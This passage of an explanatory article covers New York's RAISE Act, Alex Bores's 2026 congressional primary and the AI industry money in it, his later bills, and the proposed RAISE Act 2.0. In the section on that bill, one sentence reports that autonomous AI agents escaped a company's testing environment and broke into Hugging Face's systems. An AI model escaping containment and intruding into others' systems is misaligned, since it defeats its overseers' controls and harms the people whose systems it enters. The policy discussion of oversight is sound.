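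Hochul was responsible for only part of the weakening. MultiState compared the final law with the four demands in the memo that Bores released with the original bill. The June amendment had removed two of those demands, outside review and worker protection, six months before the governor's draft. The other two, the safety plan and incident reporting, survived the bargaining, but the final law defines incidents much more narrowly.

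The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions taken from California's law match its text by about 95 percent and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect. The percentage is a poor guide to the effect, because a single sentence can matter more than pages of definitions. But the overlap suggests that the Act's value lies mainly in where it differs from California's law. The big developers already have to publish a safety plan under that law, and New Yorkers can read it online, so requiring the same plan again adds little beyond a second attorney general who can enforce it.

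Most of what New York adds therefore depends on the new office. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar general power to make rules. New York's office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and the law's examples include having companies provide information after an incident and send the office their safety plans. The office might try to use this power to make companies report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt. A company could answer that the legislature had defined reportable incidents and left that one out, and a court would have to decide. Starting in January 2028, the office must also use an annual report to recommend any changes it thinks the law needs.

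## The congressional race and its aftermath, November 2025 to December 2026

Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than three decades in Congress, and Bores entered the race for his seat in October. New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the neighborhoods on either side of Central Park, is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 effectively decided the seat.

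In November 2025, before Hochul had decided on the RAISE Act, the super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with a candidate. The progressive news site Common Dreams named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the super PAC's backers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund it, according to Gioino.

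### Why Leading the Future chose him

The super PAC cited the RAISE Act as its reason, accusing Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry. By the day of the primary, its tone was milder. Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the group wanted a national framework for AI and that claims it opposed regulation were "flat wrong".

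A group can consistently support one federal law and oppose fifty state laws. Bores also thought AI rules should ideally be federal, and he was running for Congress, which could pass them. The disagreement was over how strict a federal law should be and what states could do until one passed.

Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores's campaign, told Janssen that the group also wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would end their careers. Politico described the tactic similarly in March 2026. This is plausible, because the industry would have little reason to spend millions of dollars to keep one new member out of a 435-seat House unless it expected his defeat to deter others. But it is still an inference about motive, and the claim helped Bores raise money.

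Bores responded to the November announcement on X, writing that the group was going after someone with a master's in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in tech. He said its backers were "telling on themselves" if they were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business." He followed this with a donation link.

It was a good line, but it didn't address Leading the Future's statement, which objected to his bill rather than his understanding of AI. A lawyer who had written the same bill would probably have been just as attractive a target. But his degree made it harder to present him as another politician frightened of computers.

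### Palantir in the advertisements

Opponents also used Bores's résumé against him, running advertisements that tied him to Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. The association was damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary during Donald Trump's second term.

The attack was partly accurate, since Bores had helped lead Palantir's federal business while ICE was a customer. But no public evidence shows that he worked on the ICE contract, which he says is why he left the company. An advertisement could fairly say that he had worked for a company that sold software to ICE, but not that he had built the software for deportations.

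Lonsdale helped fund the attack even though he had co-founded Palantir, the company that the advertisements portrayed as a disgrace. This doesn't make the facts in the advertisements any less true, but it suggests that the funders chose Palantir because it would hurt Bores with Democrats, not because they objected to the connection themselves. Attacking him for the RAISE Act would have been riskier in a state where polls had found the act popular.

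Opponents also attacked Bores over his donors. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that three of the five advertisements in one commercial break during the televised June 4 debate were about Bores. The first, from Think Big, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC trying to destroy him. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

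### AI money on his side

Large sums of AI-linked money also supported Bores. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC aligned with that nonprofit, backed him. Another super PAC, DREAM NYC, had one disclosed donor, an Anthropic employee who gave $50,000. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, committed $3.5 million as what he called a "counterweight" to the attacks.

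Anthropic said that Public First Action could not use its donation for federal elections. The restriction limits the use of that money more than it limits the organization's total election spending. For example, a nonprofit with $10 million might plan to spend half on research and half on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for research only, it can spend all of its original $10 million on elections without breaking its promise to the donor.

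Near the end of the race, unions and progressive groups also helped fund advertising for Bores. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports that the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party were among the funders of the Guardrails Alliance. The group had raised $5 million and spent $250,000 of it on two videos supporting Bores, released five days before the vote. One included the claim that "AI oligarchs" were spending millions to buy the seat. Like Think Big's advertisement, it mentioned only one side's AI money.

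Bores's rivals used this against him at the debate. Micah Lasher, an Assembly member and former Nadler aide, said Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while Anthropic was spending $1 million and a crypto billionaire $3.5 million to elect him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, said Bores's approach to regulation was a "dream come true" for tech companies because it gave them too much control. Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?"

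That reply didn't address Lasher's point, which was reasonable because a candidate who can't coordinate with a super PAC still knows who funded it and could feel indebted to them. Bores's small donors didn't fully resolve the concern either, because City & State found in February that only 12 percent of his contributions came from inside the district.

The dates are a better defense of his past work. He wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024, well over a year before these groups spent anything on his campaign, so their money can't have bought the bill. The bill also applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly criticized it. Bores never got to vote in Congress, so there is no record to show whether the money would have influenced him there.

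Schlossberg's complaint is also partly true, since the law lets each company write its own safety plan. But before the law, a company in New York didn't have to write one. The complaint is an argument for a stronger law, such as the version with an outside audit that Bores introduced in March 2025, rather than for leaving the companies alone.

The New Yorker called the race a proxy battle between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had come to disagree about regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation in 2023 but told it two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei kept supporting regulation. But calling the race a proxy battle leaves out the teachers, the crypto investor and Andreessen Horowitz, who had their own reasons for getting involved.

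### Adding up the money

News reports gave totals for the race ranging from $7 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they counted different things.

Super PACs have to report their independent expenditures, which is spending they don't coordinate with a candidate, to the Federal Election Commission. For each expenditure, they name a candidate and report whether the money supports or opposes that person. An advertisement attacking Lasher would therefore appear as spending against Lasher, even if its sponsor wanted to elect Bores. A journalist who adds up only the entries under Bores's name will miss it.

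| Amount | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $7.6 million | Gioino | Leading the Future's spending against Bores |
| About $12 million | The New York Times, June 6 | Independent expenditures for and against Bores |
| $6.5 million | The New York Times, June 6 | Four super PACs' spending for Bores or against his opponents |
| $10 million | Janssen, June 23 | Public First Action's spending in the race |
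| $21 million | Leading the Future | Spending for Bores by five super PACs |
| Over $40 million | Gioino | All outside money in the race, for any candidate |

A week before the primary, Bores used a different figure in the headline of his op-ed in The Nation, which put Silicon Valley's spending against him at $10 million. Janssen linked to that op-ed but wrote that "over $7 million" had already been spent, so the headline probably included money that the super PAC had planned or promised to spend.

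The two New York Times figures are fairly consistent with the other figures. If the $6.5 million is mostly part of the $12 million, about $5.5 million had gone into opposing Bores by early June, which could easily have grown to $7.6 million by the end. The money on his side must have grown faster. Four super PACs together had spent $6.5 million by June 6, and on June 23 Janssen reported $10 million from Public First Action alone. If the two reports counted in the same way, at least $3.5 million of that came in the last two and a half weeks.

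Leading the Future's $21 million figure is the least certain of these numbers because the super PAC was an opponent and wanted to show that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending. It also called the money "dark". Super PACs must name their donors, but those donors can include nonprofits that don't name their own, so the description can be fair even when the filings are complete.

Even if the $21 million figure is right, it and the $7.6 million total $28.6 million, which leaves over $11 million of the $40 million for spending on other candidates. By these figures, outside groups probably spent more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent to stop him, and it would be wrong to say that the AI industry spent $40 million to beat him.

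### The primary

Lasher won on June 23 and Bores came second, ahead of Schlossberg and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump. Bores carried parts of the district, winning more than half of the vote in some of them.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but that doesn't show that its spending caused the result. Before the vote, Izaguirre thought the spending seemed to have raised Bores's profile, since he had entered the race without a famous name and could now present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. His second-place finish is consistent with the attacks having cost him the seat, but also with their having made him a contender. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have had to ask the same voters about him before and after they saw the advertisements.

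The race also did not clearly test voters' opinions on AI, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and a voter who liked the law could choose either of the top two candidates. Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement. When The New York Editorial Board interviewed Bores in May, the first question about the race was why voters should reject Nadler's choice. Bores praised Nadler and said the election was about what was coming next, not the past 34 years.

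Much of that interview covered subjects unrelated to computers, any of which could have mattered more to a voter than a threshold for frontier models. The journalists asked about aid to Israel, West Bank settlements and military spending, and pressed Bores on a plan to tear down and rebuild public housing in Chelsea. Residents had voted for the plan, with 57 percent in favor on a turnout of 26 percent. Bores liked it but doubted that the vote still reflected their wishes. Ben Smith, one of the interviewers, suggested that this was how people who say they want more housing end up opposing particular projects.

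National polls show that people wanted more regulation, but they don't measure how much this affected votes in this election, since a voter can hold a firm opinion about AI and still choose a candidate because of another issue, such as rent. Gioino cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said that government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Pew survey that Wimbish cites, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40 percent expected a negative one.

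### Chatbots, genes and data centers

Bores released a national AI plan in February 2026, during the campaign. He also kept working on narrower bills in Albany, and one of them became law after he lost.

Hochul signed a bill from Bores and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on October 28 that restricts companion chatbots for users under 18. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that the law prohibits these chatbots from encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The law also targets chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional relationships with minors, promote sexual content or discourage a child from asking a trusted adult for help. The attorney general can act against companies that break it. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after what they called a harmful relationship with a chatbot, welcomed the law.

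Critics had said that the RAISE Act did not address this kind of harm. The new law addresses it for minors. It prohibits specific chatbot behavior, whereas the RAISE Act requires companies to consider what their models might do in the worst case. Parents can see a violation of the chatbot law in a chat log, but they could not see that a company's test for biological weapons was inadequate.

When the Assembly and Senate texts matched, the Assembly's was on its third amended version and the Senate's on its second. In mid-October, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *New York still needs more AI regulation* that bills on chatbots and data centers had passed and awaited Hochul's decision. Bores had co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which the legislature passed on June 4.

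The legislature also passed a biosecurity bill that Bores co-sponsored, which would require companies that make artificial DNA to screen orders for pathogens. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Screening software compares that sequence with those of known dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the company investigates any close match before making the DNA.

In the dispute over the RAISE Act, Will Rinehart, the critic at the American Enterprise Institute, had argued that the hard part of a biological attack was getting the materials. If he was right, this bill's rule about materials is worth having whatever a chatbot can explain. Suppose again that 1 in 10 would-be attackers can get the materials and that, with a model's help, 1 in 10 can follow the method, so that 1 in 100 can do both. If screening cuts the share who can get the materials to 1 in 100, only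 1 in 1,000 can do both, the same share in this example as before the model helped anyone.

In practice, screening would miss some orders. A buyer could split an order among several companies or use one that New York's law doesn't reach, and a sufficiently altered sequence might not match anything in the database. Even so, of Bores's bills, this one probably has the clearest connection between a technical step and the disaster he talked about most, and it doesn't depend on agreement about how dangerous AI is.

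### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027, ahead of the 2028 presidential election.

The organization aims to get Democrats to agree on AI policy. Bores told Gioino that most voters have "an answer key in their head" for subjects such as Medicare, but that with AI even the questions were still open. The organization plans to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats already trust and help each develop its own AI agenda, instead of handing them a finished one. Bores wants the agendas to share a "floor" of common aims, a word he had also used for the RAISE Act. The organization will work in 11 battleground states through groups already active there.

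This closely resembles how he built the coalition for the RAISE Act. It is also partly a response to having less money. Bores said he wished he had the resources to match Leading the Future. Spread evenly over 11 states, the full $30 million would be about $2.7 million per state, roughly a third of what Leading the Future spent against him in one congressional district.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the week before had increased interest in AI safety in Washington. Bores said that 16 members of Congress had contacted him since then, and seven major presidential candidates since the primary. All were Democrats, although he said he was open to working with anyone. The RAISE Act had passed with votes from both parties, but an organization that starts inside one party may find it hard to recruit the other later.

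Gioino compares the problem to gun control. Nearly 90 percent of Americans in both parties support background checks, but Congress rarely acts. People usually blame a well-funded lobby that defeats a large but unfocused majority. If AI is similar, another poll showing that voters want regulation will change little. Who Decides would have to convince politicians that they would lose votes over the issue, and the primary had given them no clear evidence of that.

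The nonprofit may also face questions about its donors. Nonprofits in the United States usually don't have to name donors publicly, so Lasher's question about whom Bores would owe could come up again at an organization that hopes to advise presidential candidates.

### RAISE Act 2.0

In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes tried to strengthen the RAISE Act, which he and Bores had passed, by introducing two bills that would restore provisions it had lost. Under one, which the New York State Senate published, a developer would hire an unaffiliated "third party verifier" to check that the developer was following its own safety plan. The other would have the state's new AI office set minimum standards for those plans, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk." Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists that bill as in committee since May 15.

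At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, a much more ambitious bill that they call the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that they cited recent incidents with AI systems as their reason. In July, a group of autonomous AI agents had escaped from a company's internal testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

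The table compares its main terms with the two earlier versions.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law taking effect in January 2027 | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that have spent over $1 billion in three years |
| Outside check | None | None | Examiners licensed by the state |
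| Reports on automated AI research | None | None | Every three months |
| State power to stop something | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Fines only | Limits on computing, and court orders |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

The $1 billion threshold is again based on what a company spends, as Bores's own $100 million test was. It would cover a well-funded startup with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, once the company had spent enough. The existing law's revenue test, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes, would not. Neither spending test would cover a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The definition of development spending could also matter a good deal, since salaries and failed experiments can cost as much as a final training run.

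The penalties look like the ones Hochul agreed to, but they apply per day, so a first violation that lasted eleven days could cost more than the maximum in the June 2025 bill.

The bill's main new subject is automated research, in which a company uses its AI models to help develop the next ones. Covered companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their research was automated, report a significant increase within 72 hours, and assess their risks every 90 days.

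A simple calculation shows why a regulator might want to know this quickly. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work of developing a model, almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

If AI does half of the work, development is twice as fast. At 90 percent it is ten times as fast, and at 95 percent twenty times. Those last five points add about as much speed as all the earlier progress, so a company's quarterly figure for AI's share of the work could look almost the same while its pace doubled.

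The formula is too simple, because experiments also take computer time, no matter how fast an AI can design them. Measuring *p* would be difficult too. If a model writes 95 percent of a laboratory's code but people still choose every experiment, a company could honestly report either a high or a low number. The state would have to define the measure before it could compare companies, or even compare one company's numbers from different quarters.

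Since experiments need computers, a regulator can also try to limit computing. The bill would let a state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), restrict the computing a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity or restrict a model's use in New York.

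This would be far stronger than anything Bores had proposed. His 2025 bill could stop a company from releasing or using a finished model, but it didn't limit the computation used to train one. Such a limit would also be much harder to enforce. A company could train its model in another state and argue that New York had no authority to regulate it there, and President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A court order about a model's use inside New York would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't slow the research.

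Ben Snyder of Encode, which had also backed the first RAISE Act, told StateScoop that the licensed examiners were one of the most important provisions. He wanted experts with enough technical knowledge that companies couldn't "run circles around them." He said that after the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to the company's information.

The examiners would evaluate the risk assessment itself and could object that the tests were poor, while the auditors in the bill Bores introduced in March 2025 would mainly have checked compliance. A state license might help with the worry that auditors would end up serving the companies they audited, because an examiner who went easy on a company could lose the license. The state would first have to find people who understand frontier models well and don't work for a company that makes them.

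New York's AI oversight office was still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire on September 21, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a California idea that Bores had left out of his bill.

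The state has meanwhile begun work on outside checks without waiting for the new bill. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026), published on November 10, reports that a state research center will test AI models itself instead of relying on companies' claims about their safety. The center's value will depend heavily on its access to models. Anyone can test a model already on sale, but a warning is most useful before release, and to test models used only inside a company, the center would need the company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

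Reporters credit the RAISE Act 2.0 to Gounardes and Wright, and Bores is not a lead sponsor. Several of the bill's ideas were in his earlier drafts, including a threshold based on spending, an outside check and attention to what companies do with unreleased models. His Assembly term ends on December 31, 2026, and a bill introduced so late in the year needed a sponsor who could keep working on it the next year.

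On November 2, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader. New York's two-year legislative session also runs only through December, and bills that haven't passed by then expire. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number in January 2027, when the first RAISE Act takes effect.
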